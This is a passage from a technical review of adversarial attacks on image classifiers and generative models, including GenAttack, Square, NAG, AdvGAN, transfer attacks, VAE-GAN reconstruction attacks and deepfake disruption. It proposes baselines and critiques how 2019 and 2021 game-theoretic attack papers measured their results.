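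*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest per-image counterpart of the genetic search, built for targeted attacks. Its population has only six candidates. A candidate's fitness is the log of the target class's probability minus the log of the sum of the other classes' probabilities. Each generation keeps the best candidate unchanged. To fill the other places, it selects pairs of parents, mixes their pixel values, adds random noise to some of them and clips the result to the limit. The 2019 search does not keep its best candidate unchanged. GenAttack also turns fitness into selection probabilities with an exponential function (softmax), which accepts negative values and so needs no added constant.

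The printed rule for mixing parents can favor the worse one before the attack succeeds. It takes each pixel value from the first parent with probability f₁/(f₁ + f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the parents' fitnesses. Until the attack succeeds, no candidate gives the target class more than half the probability, so fitness is never positive. With fitnesses of −1 and −3, the better parent contributes only a quarter of the pixels. A reimplementation can avoid this by using the selection probabilities for mixing as well.

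Evolutionary attacks are still in use. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of attacks that change a single pixel and found that most rely on differential evolution, which forms new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Because these attacks restrict the l0 norm, they are suitable baselines only for manipulations that also change very few pixels.

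### How to count queries

Alzantot and colleagues count each image evaluation by the network as one query. On MNIST, with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, GenAttack succeeded on every image and needed a median of 996 queries, or about 166 generations. ZOO, an older attack that estimates gradients from score differences, needed about 2.1 million.

Both GenAttack and Square report queries only for successful attacks, which can make a weak attack look efficient. In an l2 test on ImageNet, Square averaged 616 queries and another attack, SimBA, averaged 582. But SimBA failed on 12.7% of the images and Square on only 0.7%, so Square's average included harder cases. On the images where every attack in the test succeeded, Square averaged 287 queries and SimBA 563. Counting each failed attack as using its full query budget avoids this problem without dropping any images.

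Measuring recall once for a shared perturbation takes one query per image in the class. If the 2019 search scores 60,000 candidates on 6,000 training images, it uses 360 million queries. At 1,000 queries per image, GenAttack would need about 6 million for the same images. Because GenAttack needs another 1,000 for every new image, α requires fewer queries in total once the attacker has more than about 360,000 images. Scoring candidates on a few hundred images would considerably reduce the queries needed to find α.

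Square and GenAttack compute a separate perturbation for each image. A baseline with both of the 2019 restrictions could apply Square's l2 search to one δ for the whole class and keep each change only if it lowers recall. Recall is a coarse signal because it doesn't change until an image crosses the decision boundary. The average score difference would guide the search better, but the 2019 attacker doesn't have access to it.

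An attack with less information can beat one with more if the gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to resist l-infinity attacks. After they ran PGD 100 times per image with an l2 limit of 2.0, the network still classified 59.8% of images correctly. A single run of Square reduced its accuracy to 16.7%. Researchers should therefore run Square on MNIST classifiers trained to resist attacks, even when they have the weights.

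### Moving the latent code by gradient

The 2021 attack searches over latent codes, and a gradient attack can do the same. The decoder is a network, so backpropagation can continue from the pixels to the code. The gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels and J is the matrix of derivatives of each pixel value with respect to each entry of the code. The attacker moves the code in this direction, decodes it, and repeats.

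Consider the earlier classifier with score s = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1, and a decoder that turns a single number z into the image (0.5 + 0.1z, 0.5 + 0.1z). At z = 2, the image is (0.7, 0.7) and the score is 0.4. The score changes by 3 · 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2 per unit of z, so a latent attack has to lower z to 0 to reach the border, where the score is 0. This moves the image to (0.5, 0.5), an l2 change of 0.28. A pixel-level attack reaches the border with a change of only 0.13, because it can raise one value while lowering the other. The latent attack is limited to images the decoder can produce, so needing a larger change than a pixel-level attack is weak evidence that its search works poorly.

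To match the 2021 manipulation, the gradient attack should use the same VAE and apply one shift of the means and one of the variances to the whole class, with the same limit on their size. It averages the gradient over the class's images, as a universal attack does. If the program draws a random code before decoding, the attack should also average over several draws. Comparing this attack with a version that gives each image its own shifts would show how much sharing them weakens it.

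Output-only attacks also need fewer queries when they search latent codes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues mention earlier black-box attacks that search an autoencoder's latent space for this reason. Estimating a gradient from score differences takes two queries per input value, which Alzantot and colleagues put at 536,406 queries per step for a 299 by 299 colour image. The 2021 attacker controls only 100 values, so an estimate takes 200 evaluations, each covering the images in the class. The attacker needs class scores for this, because a very small step usually doesn't change the error rate.

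### Networks that generate attacks

A generative network can also learn to produce the perturbations, though the target is still a classifier rather than a generative model. Chivukula and colleagues name AdvGAN, which Chaowei Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, as earlier work of this kind. Its generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Training rewards the generator for fooling the classifier and for producing images that a discriminator classifies as real, and penalises perturbations above a chosen l2 size. After training, each image needs only one pass through the generator. Like the 2021 attack, AdvGAN learns one fixed rule from the training images and applies it to new ones, but its rule has far more than 100 parameters.

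*NAG*, by Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, instead uses a generator that turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation, a single δ for all images. The network under attack takes the discriminator's place, with its weights frozen. One part of the loss is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the network still gives to its original answer. The other part rewards the generator when two perturbations lead to different outputs, so that it doesn't produce the same δ every time.

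Mopuri and colleagues compared NAG with the original universal algorithm on 36 combinations of networks, computing δ on one network and testing it on the same network or another. NAG changed more answers in 33 of the combinations, and on average it changed 66.9% of answers, compared with 57.7% for the original algorithm. NAG is the natural baseline for the 2019 version with five attackers, because one trained generator can supply five different perturbations. A simpler alternative is to run the gradient method five times from different starting points.

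### Attacks computed on another network

Part of the 2019 procedure resembles a transfer attack, because the genetic search optimises α against a retrained CNN but the final test uses the original CNN. A baseline for that test should also compute its perturbation on the retrained CNN.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and tested them under the same conditions. For most tests, they computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a standard CNN, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255, and tried them on seven other networks and five defences. Their published averages include ResNet-50, where the attacker has full access, but the last column here excludes it.

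| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 (another CNN) | ViT (a transformer) | Average over the 12 other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 65.4% |

Iterated FGSM nearly always succeeds on ResNet-50 but transfers less well than a single step, because its many small steps fit the peculiarities of one network. GRA corrects each step using gradients at nearby points. Its success rate is two percentage points lower than iterated FGSM's on ResNet-50, but its average on other networks is three times as high. Iterated FGSM is therefore a weak baseline for judging how well a manipulation transfers, even though it is strong in white-box tests. Among attacks derived from games, Adversarial Example Games directly targets transfer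 to other networks.

A comparison of attacks needs the network's error rate without any attack as a baseline. On one adversarially trained network, FGSM had a success rate of 40.0%, iterated FGSM 39.7% and the momentum version 40.6%. Such similar rates from such different attacks suggest that the network already misclassified most of the images counted as successes.

### Noise and other controls without a search

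Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation shows how many errors come from size alone. On ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random vectors with an l2 norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale changed 10% of a network's answers, while a universal perturbation of the same size changed 85%. They estimate that noise would have to be about ten times as large to change the answer for most images.

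The noise should match the manipulation in everything except its pattern. If α changes only a patch, the noise should change only that patch. Shuffling α's pixel values is a simple way to produce this noise, since it keeps all four norms the same. Clipping can still make the actual changes differ, so the researcher should measure both changes after clipping. Several shuffles are better than one, because a single pattern may be unusually harmful by chance.

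A noise baseline is especially important for the 2019 genetic search, because the search's starting candidates may be large enough to ruin many digits before any selection or crossover. A stricter control is to draw as many random candidates as the search evaluates, of the same size, and keep the one with the highest payoff. If the genetic search does no better, its selection and crossover have contributed nothing.

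Labelled data allow another control that needs no queries. The attacker can subtract the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 9, scale the difference to α's size and add it to every 7. For the 2021 attack, the same calculation with average latent codes gives a shift towards the negative class, which is where the attack's search already moves.

The table assumes the same frozen CNN, images and perturbation size for both sides, except where it names retraining or transfer.

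| Manipulation | Baseline | What a win for the manipulation would show |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 α | Noise or shuffled α | Its pattern matters as well as its size |
| 2019 α | Best of equally many random candidates | The search makes use of its feedback |
| 2019 α | Scaled difference between class averages | The search found more than the labelled data already reveal |
| 2019 α | Square-style search for one shared δ, using recall only | The search makes better use of the same information |
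| 2019 α | Class-specific universal perturbation by gradient | The gradient search was badly tuned or got stuck, since it had more information |
| 2019 α | Per-image Square or GenAttack | The baseline ran out of queries or searched poorly, since α was open to it too |
| Five α's from five attackers | NAG, or five gradient runs | The five searches found a more harmful set of perturbations |
| 2019 retrained classifier, under newly computed attacks | Universal adversarial training | Retraining on the manipulations protects better |
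| 2021 shifts | Decoding with no shift | The shifts cause errors beyond those from decoding |
| 2021 shifts | Random shift, or shift along the average difference in codes | The search over code entries adds something |
| 2021 shifts | Shared latent shift by gradient | The gradient search was badly tuned or got stuck |
| 2021 shifts | AdvGAN at equal pixel size | The generator was poorly trained, or the VAE's restrictions helped on new images |
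| Either, on a network the attack never queried | Momentum FGSM or GRA from the same substitute | The manipulation transfers better |

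## Deciding what counts as a successful attack on a GAN

All the baselines so far attack classifiers. For a GAN, what counts as success depends on which part is under attack.

### Four possible targets

"Attacking a GAN" can mean attacking any of these networks:

| Target | Input | Output | Success | Where size is measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-trained classifier | Image | Class label | Wrong label | Pixels of the input |
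| Discriminator | Real or generated image | Probability that the image is real | Wrong decision between real and generated | Pixels of the input |
| Encoder and decoder that reconstruct an image | Image | Reconstructed image | The reconstruction shows something else | Pixels of the input |
| Generator that translates images | Image, often with a requested change | Altered image | The output is far from the one without an attack, or useless for its purpose | Pixels of the input |

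A GAN-trained classifier is an ordinary CNN, so attacks on it require no new measure of success. The GAN columns in the tables of the 2019 and 2021 game papers refer to this kind of classifier. AdvGAN also attacks classifiers, despite its name.

A discriminator is also a classifier, with the classes "real" and "generated". Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020), in *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*, count an attack on it as successful if the perturbation changes its decision. This can be trivially easy, because if training goes as intended, generated images come to look like real ones and the discriminator gives both a probability near one half, so a tiny perturbation can change its decision. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the discriminator's error rate before the attack. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021)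 point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* that users can discard the discriminator after training, so attacks on it also matter less in deployed systems.

Some discriminators also predict an image's class. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) trained one on generated images and on real images perturbed with PGD. On CIFAR-10, adding the generated images raised accuracy under a strong attack from 29.6%, with adversarial training alone, to 36.4%. These figures can be compared with a CNN's robust accuracy because both networks choose among the same classes.

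The generator of a standard GAN takes only a latent code as input, so an attacker can perturb only that code. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, tested this kind of attack on VAE decoders. They used PGD to search within a fixed distance of the original code for the code whose decoded image differed most from the original decoded image. As with the 2021 manipulations, the size of a shift in the latent code has no fixed equivalent in pixels.

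### Reconstruction: three attacks on a VAE-GAN

A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose decoder also trains against a discriminator, which improves its reconstructions. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, perturbed so that the receiver's decoder turns the picture's code into a request for money.

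Kos and colleagues tested three attacks. Each minimises a loss plus λ times the size of the input change, and they differ in the loss:

- The classifier attack freezes the VAE-GAN, trains a new classifier on its latent codes, and perturbs the image until this classifier chooses the target class.
- The autoencoder-loss attack makes the reconstruction of the perturbed image match the reconstruction of a target image. It adapts the loss that trains a VAE. It has to run the decoder at every step, so it took about three times as long as the other two.
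- The latent attack moves the code of the perturbed image towards the code of the target image, without running the decoder.

The attacked model outputs an image, so measuring success requires deciding what the image shows. An attacker who needs only one success can look at the results, but thousands of results have to be labelled automatically. Kos and colleagues fed each reconstruction back into the encoder and labelled it with their latent-code classifier. This gives two success rates: the share of reconstructions classified as any digit other than the original, and the share classified as the target digit.

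The classifier attack shows why success must be judged from the reconstruction. When the classifier labelled the perturbed MNIST images directly, it chose the target digit almost every time. But only 52.0% of the reconstructions showed a wrong digit, and 22.3% showed the target digit. When the target was a 4, no source digit was ever reconstructed as a 4, and most of the reconstructions looked like 5s. The attack had found codes that fooled the added classifier but usually did not make the decoder produce the target digit.

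The table averages both rates over all 90 pairs of source and target digits, weighting each pair equally. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Data | Attack | Mean l2 size of input change | Any wrong digit | Target digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier | 3.36 | 52.0% | 22.3% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder loss | 3.68 | 95.1% | 84.3% |
| MNIST | Latent | 2.96 | 96.1% | 76.1% |
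| SVHN | Autoencoder loss | 2.36 | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| SVHN | Latent | 2.80 | 82.2% | 50.7% |

Kos and colleagues found no value of λ that made the classifier attack work on SVHN.

On MNIST, the autoencoder-loss attack seems better at hitting the target, but the two attacks used different target images. The image of an 8 chosen for the latent attack happened to be a poor target, and no reconstruction counted as an 8, whichever digit the attack started from. Without that target, the latent attack reaches 84.5% and the autoencoder-loss attack 82.8%. Another table is meant to compare the two attacks on the same target images, but it gives identical results for all 90 pairs, to two decimal places. Kos and colleagues call this expected, but two different losses are unlikely to agree that closely, so one table is probably a copy of the other.

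The 26.7% rate of wrong digits on SVHN may have nothing to do with the attack. The attack produced its target digit 2.8% of the time, close to the 3.0% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The rate of wrong digits also depends mostly on the source digit and hardly on the target. Both patterns would appear if the VAE-GAN and the classifier made mistakes on about a quarter of the images even without an attack. Measuring the same rate on unperturbed images would show whether they do.

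The judge shares an encoder with the network under attack, so an image that misleads the encoder could also mislead the judge. A separate CNN that classifies the reconstruction from its pixels would give better evidence. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, also object that the class shows only whether the output is a 0, when the attacker may want a particular 0. Their alternative also works for faces and other images without labels.

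For each pair of original and target images, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran the attack with 51 different weights on the size of the input change. They plotted the distance between output and target against the size of that change, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1. The area under this curve measures the model's resistance to the attack. If the distance is 1 with no input change, 0.2 at half the maximum change and 0 at the maximum, the area is 0.35. A model whose output hardly changes would have an area close to 1.

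The result still depends on which attack is used. One version of DRAW, an autoencoder that builds up its image over 16 steps, scored 0.95 against attacks on its latent code but only 0.47 against attacks on its output. Testing only the latent attack would have made the model look almost immune.

### Translation: disrupting a face editor

A translating generator turns one image into another, such as by changing a person's hair from brown to blond. The "attacker" of such a generator is usually protecting someone. The owner of a photograph perturbs it before publishing it, so that a face-editing system produces a visibly damaged picture. Papers therefore often call the attack a "proactive defense" or "immunization".

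In *Disrupting Deepfakes*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) look for the perturbation δ that maximises the distance between G(x + δ) and G(x), while keeping the l-infinity norm of δ within ε = 0.05. In principle, a disruption is successful if a viewer would notice that someone had altered the image. In practice, they count an output as disrupted if its error, which they call L2, is at least 0.05, because distortions in their example images were very noticeable at or above that level.

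The tests covered StarGAN, which changes hair colour, gender and age; GANimation, which changes facial expressions; and two generators for other scenes. I-FGSM, the iterated form of FGSM, ran for 20 steps.

| Generator | FGSM: mean error | FGSM: disrupted | I-FGSM: mean error | I-FGSM: disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.332 | 100% | 1.525 | 100% |
| pix2pixHD (street scenes) | 0.118 | 96% | 1.110 | 100% |
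| CycleGAN (photographs to Monet) | 0.039 | 22% | 0.802 | 100% |
| CycleGAN (zebras to horses) | 0.040 | 21% | 0.242 | 100% |
| GANimation | 0.017 | 0% | 0.046 | 34.9% |
| GANimation, ε = 0.1 | 0.024 | 1.5% | 0.098 | 93.9% |

The paper writes L2 as an ordinary norm, but its numbers fit only a mean squared error. L2 can't be an ordinary norm because StarGAN's average is 1.525 under L2 and 1.134 under L1, and a vector's l2 norm never exceeds its l1 norm. It can't be a root-mean-square error either, since that is never smaller than the mean absolute error, and GANimation's averages are 0.046 under L2 and 0.142 under L1. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (Baek, Seo and colleagues, 2026) also lists the threshold as a mean squared error.

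A mean absolute error above 1 is also impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Such generators usually output values from −1 to 1. On that scale, ε = 0.05 is about 6 of the 255 grey levels, and a mean squared error of 0.05 is a root-mean-square change of about 29 grey levels. Success therefore means the generator amplified the perturbation at least 4.5 times.

### How much the threshold decides

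GANimation's average error under I-FGSM is 0.046, just below the threshold of 0.05, where small changes in the error or the threshold affect the success rate most. For example, five outputs with errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.045, 0.055 and 0.08 would have the same average, but their success rate would be 40% at a threshold of 0.05, 60% at 0.04 and 20% at 0.06. Doubling ε roughly doubled GANimation's average error, which pushed most outputs above the threshold and raised the share of successful attacks from about a third to almost all.

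The success rate does not distinguish between errors above the threshold, however much they differ in size. I-FGSM disrupted every output of StarGAN and of the CycleGAN for horses, although the average error was six times as large on StarGAN. At a threshold of 0.5, the success rate for horses could be at most 48%, because the average error was only 0.242. For the same reason, the success rate understates the benefit of defences. When Ruiz and colleagues trained StarGAN's generator and discriminator on perturbed images, the average error under a PGD attack fell from 0.981 to 0.136, but the success rate fell only from 100% to 87.6%.

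Under this threshold, a complete success can count as a failure. In one experiment, Ruiz and colleagues tried to make the generator return the photograph unchanged, which is arguably the best result for the photograph's owner. Without an attack, the edited images differed from the originals by an average mean squared error of 0.0215. An attack that completely blocks an average edit therefore changes the output by about 0.0215, less than half of what counts as a disruption.

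Other definitions also have problems. Baek and colleagues print one that selects the pixels whose colour changed by more than 0.5, then requires the mean squared change over those pixels to exceed 0.05. The squared change at every selected pixel is already above 0.25, so the second condition is always met, and a single pixel whose colour changed by more than 0.5 is enough for success. A different definition accepts an output if it passes any of three tests, for pixel error, perceived difference or change of identity. The resulting success rate is at least as high as the rate under any one of those tests.

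The number of steps matters as much as it does for classifiers, and part of GANimation's apparent resistance comes from a weak attack. With 20 PGD steps and ε = 0.05, Ruiz and colleagues disrupted 30.4% of GANimation's outputs. In a later experiment, apparently also on GANimation, 80 steps disrupted 68.7%, and a perturbation built to work for every requested expression disrupted 75.6%. An attacker who knows the requested expression could use that perturbation too, so even the 80-step attack had not found the best one.

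### What can be compared

Attack success rates for classifiers and generators should not be listed in the same column of a table. A classifier's own decision boundary determines whether an attack changes its answer, but for a generator, researchers must choose a threshold for how much the output has to change. If an attack fools a CNN on 35% of images and disrupts 34.9% of GANimation's outputs, the similar rates don't show that the networks are equally vulnerable, because changing the threshold from 0.05 to 0.04 would alter only the second number. Judging a generator's output with a classifier, as Kos and colleagues did, replaces the threshold with class labels, but the result then depends on both networks.

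Reconstructed images typically change gradually as the perturbation grows. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) reports that a classifier's probability for the wrong class jumps instead. According to Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, the same work found a linear trade-off for both autoencoders and classifiers, so the jump probably comes from converting scores into probabilities. Reporting only a classifier's label hides gradual change, but the label is what users see.

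Researchers can compare one attack across several generators if the images, input limit, number of steps and output scale are the same. They can also compare several attacks on one generator. Baek and colleagues tested seven protection methods on eight face generators, three of which are diffusion models (networks that start from noise and remove it in many small steps). The table gives the mean squared error of the output for two of the methods. The latent attack is from Kos and colleagues.

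| Generator | Type | PGD on the output | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | GAN | 1.372 | 0.096 |
| pSp-mix | GAN | 0.543 | 0.083 |
| SimSwap | GAN | 0.044 | 0.012 |
| DiffAE | Diffusion | 0.119 | 0.062 |
| DiffSwap | Diffusion | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| DiffFace | Diffusion | 0.007 | 0.014 |

PGD causes 14 times as much error as the latent attack on StarGAN, but only half as much on DiffFace. Ruiz and colleagues had also found PGD stronger on StarGAN, with an error of 1.365 against 0.817 for the best version of the latent attack. Both comparisons favour PGD somewhat because it directly maximises a distance between outputs, which makes it more striking that PGD causes less error than the latent attack on two of the diffusion models.

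Comparing errors between rows is riskier. On StyleCLIP, another of the GANs, PGD reached a mean squared error of 5.41, but the maximum for two images with values from −1 to 1 is 4, so the outputs must have left that range or used a different one. The generators also do different jobs, and an attack can cause less pixel error in a face swap that copies only identity from the protected photograph than in an editor that reproduces the whole picture.

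Pixel error can fail to measure what matters to someone who wants to prevent a generator from producing their image. Baek and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure the identity distance between the original photograph and the output, then compared it with the distance the generator causes without an attack. On DiffAE, a method called NullSwap roughly doubled this distance, the best result of the seven methods, but its pixel error was only 0.005, which ranked near the bottom.

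The most complete comparison is a curve of output change against input change for each generator, with the strongest available attack at every point. Suppose that one image leads to these output errors:

| Input limit ε | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator A** | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| **Generator B** | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.200 |

With the limit and threshold both at 0.05, only generator B counts as disrupted. But the curves show that generator A is more sensitive to small perturbations, and readers can apply their own threshold to them. To compare game-theoretic and gradient-based attacks, one would plot a curve for each attack on the same generator.

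### Diffusion models as the newer target

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 on attacking image generators concerns diffusion models, especially editors that follow written instructions, but GANs remain common targets in research on faces. Five of the eight generators in Baek and colleagues' benchmark are GANs, and *Adaptive Equilibrium* (2026) continues earlier work on disrupting several deepfake models with one method.

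Some of the older attacks also apply to diffusion editors, many of which first compress the image with a VAE encoder and then work on the latent code. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this structure to avoid the computation needed to differentiate through the whole editor. An attack on the encoder has the same form as the latent attack on a VAE-GAN, although the rest of the network is different.

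Attacks that maximise the change in the output seem to weaken during denoising. When Baek and colleagues increased DiffAE's sampling steps from 10 to 200, the error caused by PGD fell from 0.120 to 0.019, with most of the drop by 20 steps. They conclude that repeated denoising weakens the perturbation. However, a perturbation optimised for 10 steps could also weaken at 200 because the generator has changed, so a strict test would recompute it for each setting. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, say that later denoising may also undo the effect of attacks that target an intermediate stage. Their method maximises the average deviation over several possible continuations of the denoising process.

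Evidence is less settled on whether attacks transfer between models. *MIRAGE* states that perturbations computed for one diffusion model do not transfer to another. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) nevertheless treats transfer as a realistic goal. It computes one shared perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, and tests it on two other Stable Diffusion versions and a separate editor. In Baek and colleagues' tests, which include GANs, strong attacks usually became much weaker on generators they had not been optimised for.

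The definition of success used for GANs is also unreliable for diffusion editors, because they can produce many valid edits of the same picture. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the instruction was to turn a woman into a witch. The editor gave her heavy make-up in the unprotected photograph and features such as a pointed hat in the protected ones. Compared with the unprotected edit, the outputs for two protection methods had very different PSNRs, 14.5 and 21.3 decibels, but both protections had failed because the editor still turned her into a witch.

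Dong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if multimodal language models judge that the output doesn't follow the instruction or is too damaged to use. Their success rate is closer to what the photograph's owner cares about, but it depends on which models do the judging, and the editing model sometimes fails without any attack. Running the editing model on the unprotected photograph with several random seeds would show how often it fails and how much ordinary edits vary.

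## What the published comparisons of these manipulations tested

The tables in the 2019 and 2021 game papers have columns named after several GANs and, in 2021, after the gradient attacks FGSM and DeepFool. These names refer to the images used to train a classifier, and nearly every score measures how well a classifier performed against the papers' own manipulations. None of these columns reports an attack on a GAN or the success of a gradient attack.

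### The 2019 scores

Chivukula and Liu used eight pairs of MNIST digits. For each pair, they trained a CNN on real digits and measured its F1 score on unaltered test images and then on manipulated ones. They also trained CNNs on images from four GANs (DCGAN, IWGAN, BEGAN and InfoGAN) and tested them on manipulated images. They ran this experiment with the genetic search and with simulated annealing, each with one attacker and with five. The table gives the mean F1 over the eight pairs, calculated from the published scores. All columns except the first are for manipulated test images, and the last is for the retrained classifier, which learned from manipulated training images.

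| Attack | Real data, no attack | Real data | DCGAN | IWGAN | BEGAN | InfoGAN | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One genetic | 0.894 | 0.585 | 0.731 | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.920 |
| One annealing | 0.917 | 0.630 | 0.721 | 0.729 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.956 |
| Five genetic | 0.895 | 0.647 | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.761 | 0.756 | 0.883 |
| Five annealing | 0.900 | 0.647 | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.772 | 0.783 | 0.909 |

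The manipulations cause errors in the CNN trained on real digits. With one genetic attacker, the CNN's F1 falls for every digit pair, by between 0.14 (7 and 9) and 0.44 (1 and 4).

This CNN was weak to begin with, though. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, report that an ordinary four-layer CNN classified 99.3% of MNIST test images correctly across all ten digits. An F1 of 0.894 on only two digits corresponds to an error rate of about 11% if the errors fall evenly on both. A CNN with that many errors on clean digits probably has many more images close to its decision boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the classification. The drop in F1 may therefore be larger than it would be for a well-trained network.

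The scores also vary a lot between experiments. For the digits 4 and 9, the F1 on unaltered images was 0.819, 0.958, 0.861 and 0.821 in the four experiments. The choice of attack can't affect these scores, so the differences must come from training or from how the data were sampled. The evidence is also weak for Chivukula and Liu's conclusion that genetic attacks are better than annealing attacks. Against the CNN trained on real data, with one attacker, the genetic attack lowered mean F1 by 0.31 and the annealing attack lowered it by 0.29. With five attackers, both lowered it by 0.25.

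### What the GAN columns can show

The attacker searched for α against the CNN trained on real digits, and Chivukula and Liu then tested the other classifiers on the result. The attacker never played against the GAN-trained classifiers, so the GAN columns show results for a transfer attack. In all four experiments, the GAN-trained classifiers did better on average under this attack than the CNN for which α was computed.

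Chivukula and Liu nevertheless conclude that GANs are vulnerable to the manipulations. The tables don't show this even for GAN-trained classifiers, because they give no F1 for these classifiers on unaltered images. Under one genetic attacker, the DCGAN-trained classifier has a mean F1 of 0.73, which could be a large drop from its F1 without an attack or no drop at all.

Training on synthetic images can lower accuracy a lot without any attack. Shmelkov and colleagues trained classifiers on GAN images and tested them on real ones:

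| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.3% | 92.8% | 69.4% |
| SNGAN | 99.0% | 82.2% | 45.0% |
| DCGAN | – | 65.0% | 3.5% |

Newer and larger GANs have this problem too. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, found that an image classifier lost more than a quarter of its accuracy when it trained on the output of BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN. The loss can be tiny on MNIST, as it was with SNGAN. But SNGAN isn't one of the four GANs in the 2019 paper, and a CNN that reached only about 0.9 on real digits might have done much worse on generated ones.

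Some of the 2019 scores suggest that the training data matter more than the attack. For the digits 3 and 8, the InfoGAN-trained classifier scored 0.7314, 0.7316, 0.7315 and 0.7316 in the four experiments, and the IWGAN-trained one stayed between 0.648 and 0.653, while the CNN trained on real data ranged from 0.518 to 0.746. Four separately computed attacks would be unlikely to damage a classifier by almost exactly the same amount, but a classifier that barely reacts to α would produce such similar scores.

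Other scores look like those of a classifier that gives every image the same label. The data set has 7,877 images of a 1 and 6,824 of a 4. A classifier that labels every image a 4 gets an F1 of 0.634 if the program calculates F1 for the digit 4. Half of the 16 GAN scores for this pair lie between 0.631 and 0.636. For 5 and 8, labeling every image an 8 gives 0.684, and 12 of the 16 scores lie between 0.675 and 0.690. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the program calculated F1 for the higher digit, although the paper calls the lower one the positive class. The attack may then have turned nearly all the lower digits into higher ones, or the classifiers may have labeled nearly every image as the higher digit even before the attack. An F1 on unaltered images would show which happened.

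### Whether five attackers beat one

Chivukula and Liu's scores don't support their claim that attacks with several attackers are better than attacks with one. Across both searches and all five kinds of training data, five attackers produce a lower mean F1, and so a stronger attack, in four of ten comparisons. Against the CNN trained on real data, mean F1 is 0.647 with five genetic attackers and 0.585 with one, and the attack with five is weaker on six of the eight digit pairs. With DCGAN training data, the attack with five is stronger, with a mean F1 of 0.709 compared with 0.731 for one.

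The scores don't prove that one attacker is better than several. A paired t-test on the eight digit pairs, which compares the average difference with how much it varies from pair to pair, gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the genetic attack on the real-data CNN. A difference at least this large would be fairly common even if the number of attackers had no effect.

Adding more attackers doesn't help because of how the experiment combines them. F1 is a ratio of counts, and pooling the five manipulated copies of the test images adds up the numerators and the denominators, so the pooled F1 always lies between the lowest and highest of the five separate scores. The five attackers together therefore can't do better than the best one alone.

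A combined attack would be stronger only if it used the most harmful manipulation for each image. Suppose each of five attackers fools the CNN on a different 20 of 100 images. The pooled error is 20%, but an attacker who could choose among the five manipulations would succeed on every image. The 2019 paper doesn't report an error rate that counts an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this kind of count. A later PhD thesis, *Adversarial training for machine learning classifiers against multiple adversaries*, models several attackers with a Bayesian Stackelberg game instead.

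### Why the retrained classifier may look too good

In 20 of the 32 combinations of experiment and digit pair, the retrained classifier does better on manipulated images than the original CNN does on clean ones. For 7 and 9, the original CNN has an F1 of 0.800 on clean images, while the classifier retrained against one genetic attacker has an F1 of 0.9987 on manipulated images. An attack should make the task harder, so resistance to the attack can't fully explain these scores.

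One possible explanation is that α identifies the digit's class. Suppose the program adds the same α to every 7 and leaves the 9s unchanged. A CNN trained on these images can learn to detect α and ignore the digit's shape. It would then score almost perfectly on test images with the same α, but it might misclassify an ordinary 7 or label a 9 as a 7 if α were added to it. It is unclear from the paper whether the program also added α to the 9s, which would remove this shortcut.

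Extra training could also explain part of the gain, since the original CNN was weak and might have improved with another round of training on more images, even without an attack. With five attackers, the retrained classifier sees five manipulated copies of the training set. Retraining a second CNN for just as long on unaltered or randomly perturbed images would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training alone.

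Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a defended classifier's accuracy on clean images, because a defence that lowers it may be of little use. The 2019 tables don't report this accuracy for the retrained classifier, or its accuracy on new manipulations computed against it.

### The 2021 columns

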